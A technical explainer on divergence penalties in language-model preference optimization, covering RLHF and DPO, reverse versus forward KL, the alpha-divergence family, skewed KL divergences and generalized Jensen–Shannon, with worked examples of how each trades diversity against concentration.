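# Alpha-divergence and skewed-KL families in preference optimization: from mode-seeking to mass-covering

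## Preference optimization and the two directions of KL divergence

Preference optimization is the stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. People, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Because this can go too far, the usual objective also penalizes moving away from the starting model. The penalty is most often the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and many researchers blame it for a loss of variety in what trained models write. The other direction, forward KL, is reputed to preserve variety. Alpha-divergences and, after rescaling, generalized Jensen–Shannon divergences run from one direction to the other as a single parameter changes. Skewed KL divergences, a related family,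 keep one direction but soften it by mixing some of the first distribution into the second.

### From comparisons to a penalized reward

For a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. A second model, the reference (ref), stays fixed. It is normally a copy of the policy from the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

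A comparison shows which answer won but not by how much. To get numbers out of comparisons, researchers suppose that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that rewards govern choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 0.405 gives the first answer a 60% chance of winning. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network called the reward model learns the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximize

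(average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty was therefore meant partly to preserve diversity, though it is now blamed for reducing it.

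The objective has an exact solution. If the policy could take any shape whatever, the best one would be

π★(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference model gives the two equal probability. At β = 1 the best policy produces A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and A appears 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this overrepresentation of the majority for RLHF in general, and gives the case of two synonyms between which a person has no strong preference: the trained model picks one of them nearly always. Nothing has gone wrong with the optimization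 here. The narrow policy is the exact optimum of the objective at a small β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, does without the separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the solution above and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π★(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between their rewards, and so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

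−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / ref(y_l|x) ) )

The policy's log ratio, multiplied by β, now serves as the reward. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so all ratios equal one and every pair contributes the same loss, log 2. Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, giving more weight to pairs whose current log ratios are in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

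In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty, and that the makers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models from 2026, also left it out. These recipes use rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The choice of divergence therefore matters most where the reward is a fallible estimate of human preference, or where variety is valuable in itself.

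### What each direction averages over

For two distributions p and q over answers,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is the average log ratio of their probabilities over samples from the first distribution, so the order matters. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ ref), averages over the policy's own answers. To estimate it, one generates text with the policy, scores the text under both models and averages the difference in log probabilities. Forward KL, KL(ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers. The same two directions exist when the policy is compared with a target distribution it has to imitate instead of the reference model.

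Take a target that splits its probability almost evenly between two good answers, A and B, and gives a bad answer C one chance in a million. Compare two policies, one narrow and one broad, neither of which matches it (natural logarithms):

| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | almost 1 | one in a million | one in a million | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| Broad | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.26 | 0.22 |

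The two directions rank the policies in opposite order. Reverse KL penalizes the narrow policy only slightly for neglecting B, because the policy rarely produces B and so B rarely enters the average. It penalizes the broad policy heavily, because one in five of that policy's answers is something the target almost never produces. Under forward KL, half the samples are B, so the narrow policy is penalized heavily for giving B almost no probability. The broad policy's excess probability on C adds little, because C almost never enters the average. Researchers therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution) and forward KL mass-covering. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls them "exclusive" and "inclusive", respectively.

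The 0.69 in the table is a case of a general result from *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation. When a target has several separate components and the policy can reproduce only one, the reverse KL is exactly −log w, where w is that component's share of the target. Here w is 0.5, which gives 0.69. The reverse KL is lowest when the policy reproduces the component with the largest share, and for a given w it does not depend on the number or variety of the components the policy misses.

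The distinction between mode-seeking and mass-covering applies only when the policy cannot match the target. If it can, the same policy brings both divergences to zero. Researchers disagree about whether large language models are constrained in this way. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, consider the constraint realistic and argue that it is a reason against forward KL, which then puts probability between the target's modes, where good answers may be scarce. Lambert objects that the usual explanation assumes a policy with a single peak, while a language model has many.

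A second complication is that the penalty and the fitting can use different directions of KL. Ji and colleagues show that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing a reverse KL from the policy to π★, but they argue that DPO, although derived from that objective, in effect minimizes the forward KL to π★. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, either direction of penalty can produce a concentrated optimum. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" are therefore more reliable when a divergence measures distance to a target than when it penalizes leaving the reference model.

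### One formula for both

Both KLs are cases of a more general quantity. Let u = π(y|x) / ref(y|x), the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. An f-divergence is the average of some function of this ratio over answers drawn from the reference model:

D_f(π, ref) = Σ ref(y|x) · f(u)

The function f must be convex, strictly so around 1, and f(1) must be zero so that an answer whose probability has not changed contributes nothing. With f(u) = u log u, the factor u turns the average over the reference model into an average over the policy, which gives reverse KL. Setting f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used this class of divergences to extend DPO to other penalties, including the alpha-divergence, which goes from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

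The average of u under the reference model is always 1, so adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f leaves the divergence unchanged. We can therefore write reverse KL with f(u) = u log u − u + 1 and forward KL with f(u) = u − 1 − log u, both of which have a minimum of zero at u = 1. If the policy makes an answer a hundred times rarer than it was under the reference model (u = 0.01), the first function equals 0.94 and the second 3.6. As u approaches zero, the first approaches 1 and the second grows without limit. If the policy makes an answer a hundred times more common (u = 100), the values are about 362 and 94. Reverse KL therefore penalizes inflating an answer's probability more heavily than forward KL does, but its penalty for dropping an answer is bounded. Any convex f between these two makes a different trade-off, which is why a continuous family is worth studying.

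### Measuring diversity, and what its loss costs

Evaluating this trade-off requires a measure of diversity, and the common measures give conflicting results. Predictive entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers, and it is high when probability is spread over many answers. Any kind of spread raises it, including paraphrases, varying length and a long tail of nonsense.

Self-BLEU and distinct-n measure variety by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU scores the n-gram overlap between one text and a set of others. Self-BLEU computes this score for each sampled answer against the remaining samples, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in the samples by the total number, and it tends to fall as answers get longer because common phrases recur. Neither metric accounts for meaning, so ten rewordings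 of one idea count as varied, while two answers that differ only by the word "not" count as nearly identical.

For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both average 50% at k = 1. At large k, the first model approaches 100% while the second stays at 50%. Pass@k at large k therefore detects whether training has made a model unable to produce a correct answer. It does not measure variety among correct answers, since one method repeated k times counts as much as k different methods. It also counts lucky guesses as successes when answers are short enough to guess.

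A drop in pass@k matters in practice because many systems sample repeatedly and keep the best result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such drops as frequent in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, even when single-attempt accuracy improves. But more diverse outputs do not always help. In one comparison on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with a reverse KL penalty than with a forward one. It suggests the likely reason is that forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed.

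*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, through each stage of training. It samples 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, using the distance between sentence embeddings. Two finished versions, Think and Instruct, kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. Counting n-grams would have hidden this loss. In creative writing, the Think version's wording became more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80 on a metric related to distinct-n, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

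Part of the lost variety was in wrong answers, where losing it does no harm. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the drop remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. The narrowing also reduced the benefit of majority voting. Two Olmo models both scored about 49% on algebra problems, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. Taking the majority vote of 16 samples added 15% to that model's score and 7% to the other's.

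Reverse KL does not explain all of the diversity loss in these data. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in DPO, while the Instruct version lost 38% and 23%. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL to its training examples, which is the mass-covering direction. But Think's examples came from just two teacher models, and a policy that faithfully covers a narrow distribution is itself narrow. A forward KL penalty towards a reference model can therefore at best preserve the variety that the reference model still has.

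In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. As expected, the favoured side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers. The models also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when explicitly told to, and in most of the failures they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side. A smaller β made this decline worse with both RLHF and DPO. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that collapse is not inevitable. Depending on the model and the dataset, some models are more varied than the human-like target they should match.

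The right amount of diversity depends on the task, and reverse and forward KL are the two ends of a range of penalties. What do we gain and lose by moving continuously from one to the other?

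## The alpha-divergence family and what its parameter means

The alpha-divergence fills the gap between the two KLs with a continuous range of penalties. For any number α strictly between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, ref) = ( 1 − Σ ref(y|x)^α · π(y|x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

The sum measures how much the two models overlap. Each term is a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the two models assign to one answer, with weight α on the reference model and 1 − α on the policy. If the models assign the same probability to every answer, the terms are those probabilities, so the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If no answer has positive probability under both models, every term is zero and the divergence takes its largest value, 1/(α(1 − α)). This maximum is 4 at α = 1/2 and grows without limit as α approaches 0 or 1.

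Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the 1 in the numerator equals Σ [ α·ref + (1 − α)·π ]. This makes the numerator the weighted arithmetic mean minus the weighted geometric mean, summed over all answers. The arithmetic mean of two numbers is never below their geometric mean, and the two means are equal only when the numbers are equal. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the models are identical. *The α-divergences associated with a pair of strictly comparable quasi-arithmetic means* (2020) builds further families by replacing these two means with other pairs.

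To see the alpha-divergence as an f-divergence, divide each of those gaps by ref(y|x). The result is a function of the ratio u = π/ref alone:

f(u) = ( u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α ) / ( α(α − 1) )

f′(u) = ( 1 − u^(−α) ) / α

This is the generator that Wang and colleagues use in f-DPO, their extension of DPO.

### The two ends and the middle

At α = 0 and α = 1 the denominator α(1 − α) is zero, so the formula is undefined there and we take limits. Each term of the sum equals π · u^(−α) = π · e^(−α log u), which is approximately π(1 − α log u) for small α. Summing over all answers gives approximately 1 − α·KL(π ‖ ref). The numerator is therefore about α·KL(π ‖ ref) and the denominator is about α, so their quotient tends to KL(π ‖ ref), the reverse KL, as α → 0.

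Exchanging the two models and replacing α by 1 − α leaves the formula unchanged, so D_α(π, ref) = D_(1−α)(ref, π). By this symmetry, the limit at 0 also gives the limit at 1, where the divergence approaches the forward KL, KL(ref ‖ π). The generator's slope f′(u) tends to log u as α approaches 0 and to 1 − 1/u as α approaches 1, which are the slopes of the reverse and forward KL generators. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) notes that convergence holds even where one of the KLs is infinite, citing Cichocki and Amari's survey *Families of Alpha- Beta- and Gamma- Divergences* (2010).

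At α = 1/2 the two models have equal weight, and the formula reduces to

D_½(π, ref) = 4 ( 1 − Σ √(ref·π) ) = 2 Σ ( √π − √ref )²

This is the squared Hellinger distance, up to a constant factor that varies between textbooks. It is the only member of the family that is symmetric in the two models.

### Same curvature at 1, different costs far away

Differentiating once more gives f″(u) = u^(−1−α), which equals 1 at u = 1 for every α. Every member also has f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = 0, so near u = 1 they are all approximately ½(u − 1)². The parameter first appears in the cubic term, −(1 + α)(u − 1)³/6. The choice of α therefore hardly matters for a policy that has barely moved from the reference model. The penalties below are per unit of reference probability.

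| Change in the answer's probability | u | α = 0 (reverse KL) | α = 1/2 | α = 1 (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| Half as common | 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| 10% rarer | 0.9 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 |
| 10% more common | 1.1 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |
| Twice as common | 2 | 0.386 | 0.343 | 0.307 |
| 100 times more common | 100 | 362 | 162 | 94 |

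For changes of 10% the three columns differ by only a few per cent, against a factor of almost four for the hundredfold changes.

The meaning of α is most concrete at the extremes of u. If the policy gives an answer zero probability, u is zero and the penalty is f(0) = 1/(1 − α) per unit of the probability that the reference model gave it. That is 1 for reverse KL, 2 at the midpoint, 10 at α = 0.9 and infinite for forward KL. As u grows, f(u)/u approaches 1/α, which is the penalty per unit of policy probability on answers that the reference model never produces. It is infinite for reverse KL, 10 at α = 0.1, 2 at the midpoint and 1 for forward KL. Raising α therefore increases the penalty for dropping the reference model's answers and reduces the penalty for adding new ones. If the two models have no answers in common, the two penalties add up to 1/(α(1 − α)), the maximum found above.

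*APO* (Wang, 2025), short for alpha-divergence preference optimization, samples several answers to a prompt, turns their rewards into a target distribution over those answers, and trains the policy towards it. Wang (Wang Zixian, who did not co-write f-DPO) concludes from the shared curvature that a separate temperature governs how stable training is close to the target, while α governs the path the policy takes when it is far away.

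A policy can be far from its target on a whole answer even when the two nearly agree on each token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the policy gives each token of a 400-token answer a probability 2% lower than the target does, the probability of the whole answer is about 3,200 times lower, and the parabola is useless as an approximation there. The agreement near u = 1 is mathematically exact, but it may cover very little of what happens in training on long texts, at least when the divergence compares whole answers.

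The slope f′(u) shows what α does in this distant region. Its constant term, 1/α, doesn't affect how probability moves between answers, because the probabilities always add up to one. The remaining term is −u^(−α)/α, so gradient descent weights an answer by (target/policy)^α, which Wang also derives for APO. Because α is an exponent, equal increases in α multiply an answer's weight by the same factor. In the 400-token example, the weight is about 2.2 at α = 0.1, 57 at α = 0.5 and 3,200 at α = 1, compared with 1 for an answer that already has its target probability. As α approaches zero, all weights approach 1, but dividing by α magnifies the small remaining differences, which in the limit become the log ratios of reverse KL.

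### Where the family came from

Statisticians used this family long before anyone applied it to language models. To test whether a die is fair, they compare the observed count of each face with the expected count. Two standard measures of the mismatch are Pearson's chi-squared and the log-likelihood ratio, and statisticians had long argued over their merits when Read (1983), in *On Choosing a Goodness-of-Fit Test*, showed that both belong to one larger family. He also asked what the family's members share and how to choose between them. He and Noel Cressie published the family in 1984, indexed by a parameter λ.

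If the observed frequencies correspond to the policy and the expected frequencies to the reference model, then λ = −α. The log-likelihood ratio corresponds to reverse KL, at α = 0. Pearson's chi-squared is at α = −1, outside the range between the two KLs, and its f(u) is exactly ½(u − 1)². In a large sample from a fair die, the observed frequencies are close to the expected ones, so every ratio is near 1. Because all members of the family have the same curvature there, they follow the same chi-squared distribution when suitably scaled.

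Shun-ichi Amari came to the family through information geometry, which studies sets of probability distributions as curved spaces. Many families connect the two KLs, and his work gives a reason to single out this one. *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* (2021) reports that when the definition is extended to positive quantities that need not add up to one, Amari's family is the only one that belongs to both the f-divergences and the Bregman divergences, a large class that measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. This mathematical property does not imply that the family gives better language models than another family connecting the two KLs.

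### Conflicting conventions

Papers disagree about which end of the α range is forward KL, so the same value can mean nearly opposite things. f-DPO and APO put reverse KL at 0 and forward KL at 1, while α-DPG, a method from Kruszewski and colleagues, swaps them. α-DPG trains a policy towards the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers, and its α is the exponent on the policy's probability instead of the target's. An α of 0.25 in α-DPG therefore corresponds to 0.75 in f-DPO, and 0.999 corresponds to 0.001.

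In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) apply the same generator as f-DPO to the ratio of policy to target, so their α values match f-DPO's: α near 0 gives KL(π ‖ target) and α near 1 gives KL(target ‖ π). But they call the first forward KL and the second reverse KL, and note in a footnote that their order of arguments leads to descriptions that differ from those in other papers. A reader who relies on the names alone would place their best setting, α = 0.1, close to the mass-covering end, when it is close to the mode-seeking one. The swapped names also explain why Han and colleagues call DPO the reverse KL case of their method while Ji and colleagues associate it with forward KL, even though both mean KL(target ‖ π).

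Amari's own parameter runs from −1 to +1, but the name "Amari's alpha-divergence" does not fix its sign. *AMiD* (2025), a paper on distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), puts forward KL at −1 and reverse KL at +1. *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011) also puts KL(p ‖ q) at −1. *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* swaps the exponents on p and q, which moves KL(p ‖ q) to +1.

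Writing a for the value printed in a paper, the conversions are:

| Source | Reverse KL at | Forward KL at | α, with reverse KL at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (f-DPO) | 0 | 1 | a |
| Wang (APO) | 0 | 1 | a |
| Han and colleagues (f-PO) | 0, under the name "forward KL" | 1, under the name "reverse KL" | a |
| Kruszewski and colleagues (α-DPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 − a |
| *AMiD* (Amari's parameter) | +1 | −1 | (1 − a)/2 |
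| Cressie and Read (λ) | 0 | −1 | −a |

For a paper not in the table, the safest check is to find the exponent on the probability under the model being trained. If the exponent is a, the paper's scale is reversed relative to f-DPO's, and if it is 1 − a, the two scales agree.

The Tsallis divergence uses the same power sum as the alpha-divergence, with a different factor in front. With the policy as its first distribution, it equals (1 − α)·D_α, so its curvature at u = 1 is 1 − α instead of 1. Varying α in this version while holding the penalty coefficient β fixed therefore also changes the strength of the penalty, and an experiment that does this cannot separate the two effects. The Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the sum. At a fixed α strictly between 0 and 1, it ranks policies in the same order as the alpha-divergence, because both increase as the sum decreases. Their sizes differ,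 so a β that works for one may not work for the other.

### A narrow and a broad policy

Suppose the target gives two good answers 49% each and a poor answer 2%, which we can write as (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). A narrow policy, (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), concentrates on the first good answer and almost never gives the second. A broad policy, (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), keeps both but gives the poor answer nearly a third of the time. Their divergences from the target are:

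| α | Narrow policy | Broad policy | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.582 | 0.639 | narrow |
| 0.05 | 0.595 | 0.608 | narrow |
| 0.1 | 0.610 | 0.580 | broad |
| 0.25 | 0.662 | 0.506 | broad |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.415 | broad |
| 0.75 | 0.960 | 0.350 | broad |
| 1 (forward KL) | 1.238 | 0.303 | broad |

Most of the change as α goes from 0 to 1 comes from two penalties. The narrow policy's penalty for giving too little probability to the second good answer rises from 0.41 to 1.10, while the broad policy's penalty for giving too much probability to the poor answer falls from 0.59 to 0.24.

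The order flips at about α = 0.065. Above that, the broad policy stays ahead, and its lead grows with α. A step from 0 to 0.1 therefore reverses the ranking, but a step from 0.5 to 0.6 does not. Training moves through many intermediate policies rather than choosing between two fixed candidates, so the outcome may shift gradually where this table shows a switch. Even so, there is no reason to expect equal steps of α to have equal effects, or α = 0.5 to give a policy halfway between those of the two KLs.

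The flip is not always near zero, either. Kruszewski and colleagues compare a similar pair of policies, a broad one (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) and a more concentrated one (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), against the target (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives the wrong middle answer zero probability. With α converted to the f-DPO scale, forward KL is lower for the broad policy (0.42 against 0.57), but at α = 0.5 the divergence is lower for the concentrated one (0.58 against 0.75). The order flips at about α = 0.71.

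A theorem in the same paper shows why. Let m be the share of the policy's probability that falls on answers the target allows, and let π_A be the policy restricted to those answers and rescaled to add up to one. Then, again on the f-DPO scale,

D_α(π, target) = ( 1 − m^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) ) + m^(1−α) · D_α(π_A, target)

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second measures how unevenly the policy spreads probability over the correct ones. At the midpoint, the broad policy's penalty is 0.75 for wrong answers and 0 for unevenness, since it gives the two correct answers equal probability. The concentrated policy's penalties are 0.21 and 0.37. As α approaches 1, the penalty for wrong answers tends to −log m, which is modest unless nearly all of the policy's answers are wrong. As α approaches 0, it grows roughly like (1 − m)/α and eventually outweighs any difference in variety. Close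 to the reverse KL end, minimizing this divergence therefore amounts to maximizing the share of correct answers, which ordinary reinforcement learning with a correct-or-incorrect reward already does.

A setting of α = 0.3 favours the broad policy in the first example and the concentrated one in the second. The examples differ mainly in whether the target gives the poor answer a little probability or none, so a value that suits one target distribution may not suit another. In their α-DPG experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues spaced their settings very unevenly, with nine of the thirteen between 0.001 and 0.1 after conversion. Nearly half of the rise in single-attempt accuracy from α = 1 to α = 0.001 came within that interval.

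## Skewed KL divergences and the place of Jensen–Shannon

The alpha-divergence reaches the middle ground between the two KLs by changing an exponent. Another way to get there is to keep the KL formula and change what it compares. KL(p ‖ q) becomes infinite as soon as q gives zero probability to something that p can produce. Mixing a small share s of p into q prevents this, because the mixture then gives every answer at least s times the probability that p gives it. Doing so in each direction gives two skewed divergences:

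skewed reverse KL = KL( π ‖ sπ + (1 − s)ref )

skewed forward KL = KL( ref ‖ s·ref + (1 − s)π )

At s = 0 these are the ordinary KLs. At s = 1 each compares a distribution with itself and equals zero.

Suppose the policy gives 20% probability to an answer that the reference model produces once in a million times. That answer adds 2.4 to the reverse KL, or 3.8 if the reference model produces it once in a billion times. With s = 0.1, it adds 0.46 to the skewed KL in both cases, because the mixture is never less than a tenth of the policy's own probability. No log ratio in the skewed KL can exceed log(1/s), so the divergence can't either. It is also at most (1 − s) times the ordinary KL, since KL is convex in its second argument.

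### From word statistics to reinforcement finetuning

*DISTILLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of the skewed KL divergence from Lillian Lee's *On the Effectiveness of the Skew Divergence for Statistical Language Analysis* (2001). The skewed divergence is useful for word statistics because it stays finite when some counts are zero. Many word counts are zero only because the sample of text is small, and an infinite KL then reflects the sample size more than any difference between words.

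Ko and colleagues use it for distillation, where the small model, or student, is the policy and the larger one, the teacher, takes the place of the reference model. Under forward KL, the gradient weights each token by 1/u, the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the student gives a token a thousandth of the probability that the teacher does, the weight is 1,000, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Skewing changes the weight to

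(1 − s) / ( s + (1 − s)u )

which never exceeds (1 − s)/s. At s = 0.1 the limit is 9, and the token in the example gets a weight of 8.9.

A larger s also makes the divergence easier to estimate from a small batch of samples, but it shrinks the gradient. Ko and colleagues derive an upper bound on the estimation error, which appears to be lowest at an intermediate s once they compensate for the smaller gradient. The bound gives a reason to expect an intermediate s to work best, but it doesn't determine the exact value. Their preferred value, s = 0.1 in both directions, comes from experiments.

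Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, brought skewed reverse KL into reinforcement finetuning, which rewards a model for reaching correct final answers. They object that the ordinary reverse KL penalty grows without limit where the reference model gives a token almost no probability, which is where new ways of reasoning may lie. The slope of the skewed version is

f′(u) = log( u / (su + 1 − s) ) + 1 − su / (su + 1 − s)

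This slope approaches but never exceeds log(1/s) as the policy raises a token's probability, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. According to Li and colleagues, the upper bound leaves room for better reasoning, while the lack of a lower bound preserves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Ordinary reverse KL also has the second property, since its slope, log u + 1, falls without limit too. The total penalty for dropping a token stays finite in both cases, at 1 per unit of reference probability for ordinary reverse KL and 1 − s for the skewed version. Training also computes the penalty at tokens that the policy samples, so a token whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero seldom comes up. Skewing adds the cap on increases and slightly weakens the existing protection against decreases.

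*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses both skewed KLs at once with s = 0.01, which limits each divergence to log(100), about 4.6, per token. The teacher reads written feedback on the student's answer before predicting each token.

They also show that it matters whether one skews the distribution over the next token or the distribution over whole answers. Mixing whole answers is like first choosing one of the two models, with probability s for the policy, and then letting it write everything. The text so far is evidence about which model is writing. If the policy finds that text R times as probable as the reference model does, its share in predicting the next token is no longer s but

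sR / ( sR + 1 − s )

If the two models differ by 2% on each of 400 tokens, as in the previous section's example, but in the policy's favour, R is about 3,200 and a share that began at 0.01 grows to 0.97. The mixture is then almost identical to the policy, so the divergence at the next token cannot exceed 0.03 and the penalty nearly disappears for the rest of the answer. Moeini and colleagues therefore keep the share fixed at every token.

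All three papers write α for the skew weight. An α of 0.1 in *DISTILLM* means a 10% mixture and is unrelated to α = 0.1 in f-DPO.

### Where skewing leads

The two divergences have generators

skewed reverse KL: f(u) = u log( u / (su + 1 − s) )

skewed forward KL: f(u) = −log( s + (1 − s)u )

For the first, differentiating the slope above gives 1/u − s/(su + 1 − s) − s(1 − s)/(su + 1 − s)². Over a common denominator this simplifies, and the second derivatives are

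skewed reverse KL: f″(u) = (1 − s)² / ( u(su + 1 − s)² )

skewed forward KL: f″(u) = (1 − s)² / ( s + (1 − s)u )²

At s = 0 they reduce to 1/u and 1/u², the curvatures of reverse and forward KL. At u = 1 both equal (1 − s)², so skewing weakens the penalty for small departures by 19% at s = 0.1 and by 75% at s = 0.5. Moeini and colleagues computed the sum of the two KLs for pairs of randomly initialized networks, with and without a skew of 0.01. When the networks were close to each other, skewing reduced the sum by 2.0%, which agrees with the 1.99% given by 1 − 0.99². When they were further apart, the reduction was 3.3%.

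To see how skewing changes the shape of the penalty and not only its strength, divide by (1 − s)² so that the curvature at u = 1 is always 1. As s approaches 1, the rescaled curvature of skewed reverse KL tends to 1/u³ and that of skewed forward KL tends to 1. In the alpha family the curvature is u^(−1−α), so the limits are α = 2 and α = −1, if we extend the family beyond the two KLs. Written out, they are two versions of chi-squared:

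α = 2: ½ Σ (π − ref)² / π

α = −1: ½ Σ (π − ref)² / ref

Skewing reverse KL therefore leads past forward KL, and skewing forward KL leads past reverse KL.

Neither route follows the alpha family on the way. In that family, raising u by 1% lowers the curvature by about (1 + α)%, whatever the value of u. The same calculation for another generator gives an effective α that can differ from one u to the next. For skewed reverse KL it is

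effective α = 2su / (su + 1 − s)

which is twice the policy's share of the mixture's probability for that answer. It is close to 0 for answers that the policy has made very rare, 2s for answers whose probability has not changed, and close to 2 for answers that the policy has made very common. For skewed forward KL the effective α runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 − 2s at u = 1. A skewed reverse KL with s = 1/2 therefore matches ordinary forward KL for small departures, up to its overall strength, and a skewed forward KL with s = 1/2 matches ordinary reverse KL.

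Skewing can reverse how a KL divergence ranks the narrow and broad policies that the previous section compared with the target (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). Ordinary reverse KL favours the narrow policy, but a skew of about 0.018 is enough to reverse the order because it reduces the large penalty on the broad policy's poor answers. Forward KL favours the broad policy, and reversing that order takes a skew of about 0.53. The mild skews that researchers use in practice can therefore change the ranking under reverse KL but not under forward KL, at least for this target. The label "reverse" or "forward" still identifies which distribution supplies the samples, but it does not determine whether a skewed divergence is mode-seeking or mass-covering.

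### Generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence

The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with a single mixture:

M = (1 − λ)ref + λπ

JS_λ = (1 − λ) · KL(ref ‖ M) + λ · KL(π ‖ M)

The ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence is the case λ = 1/2. Ko and colleagues point out that the formula is a weighted sum of two skewed KLs, a reverse one with skew weight λ and a forward one with skew weight 1 − λ. The skew weights add up to one, so they cannot both be small, which is part of why Ko and colleagues argue for using a skewed KL on its own.

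At λ = 0 the mixture is the reference model, so the first term is KL(ref ‖ ref) = 0 and the second has zero weight. At λ = 1 the roles are exchanged and both terms are again zero. The divergence is therefore zero at both ends, however much the two models differ, and the family as written includes neither KL divergence between them.

We can recover the KLs by dividing the divergence by a factor that vanishes at the same rate. For small λ, the mixture differs from the reference model by an amount proportional to λ, so KL(ref ‖ M) is proportional to λ² and becomes negligible next to the second term, λ · KL(π ‖ M). Dividing by λ as λ approaches 0 therefore leaves KL(π ‖ ref), the reverse KL. By the same reasoning, dividing by 1 − λ as λ approaches 1 leaves the forward KL, so dividing by λ(1 − λ) gives both limits.

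The curvature leads to the same factor. The generator and its slope are

f(u) = −(1 − λ) log(1 − λ + λu) + λu log( u / (1 − λ + λu) )

f′(u) = λ log( u / (1 − λ + λu) )

Differentiating again gives λ(1 − λ) / ( u(1 − λ + λu) ). After division by λ(1 − λ), the curvature is

f″(u) = 1 / ( u(1 − λ + λu) )

This equals 1/u at λ = 0 and 1/u² at λ = 1, as expected, and it equals 1 at u = 1 for every λ.

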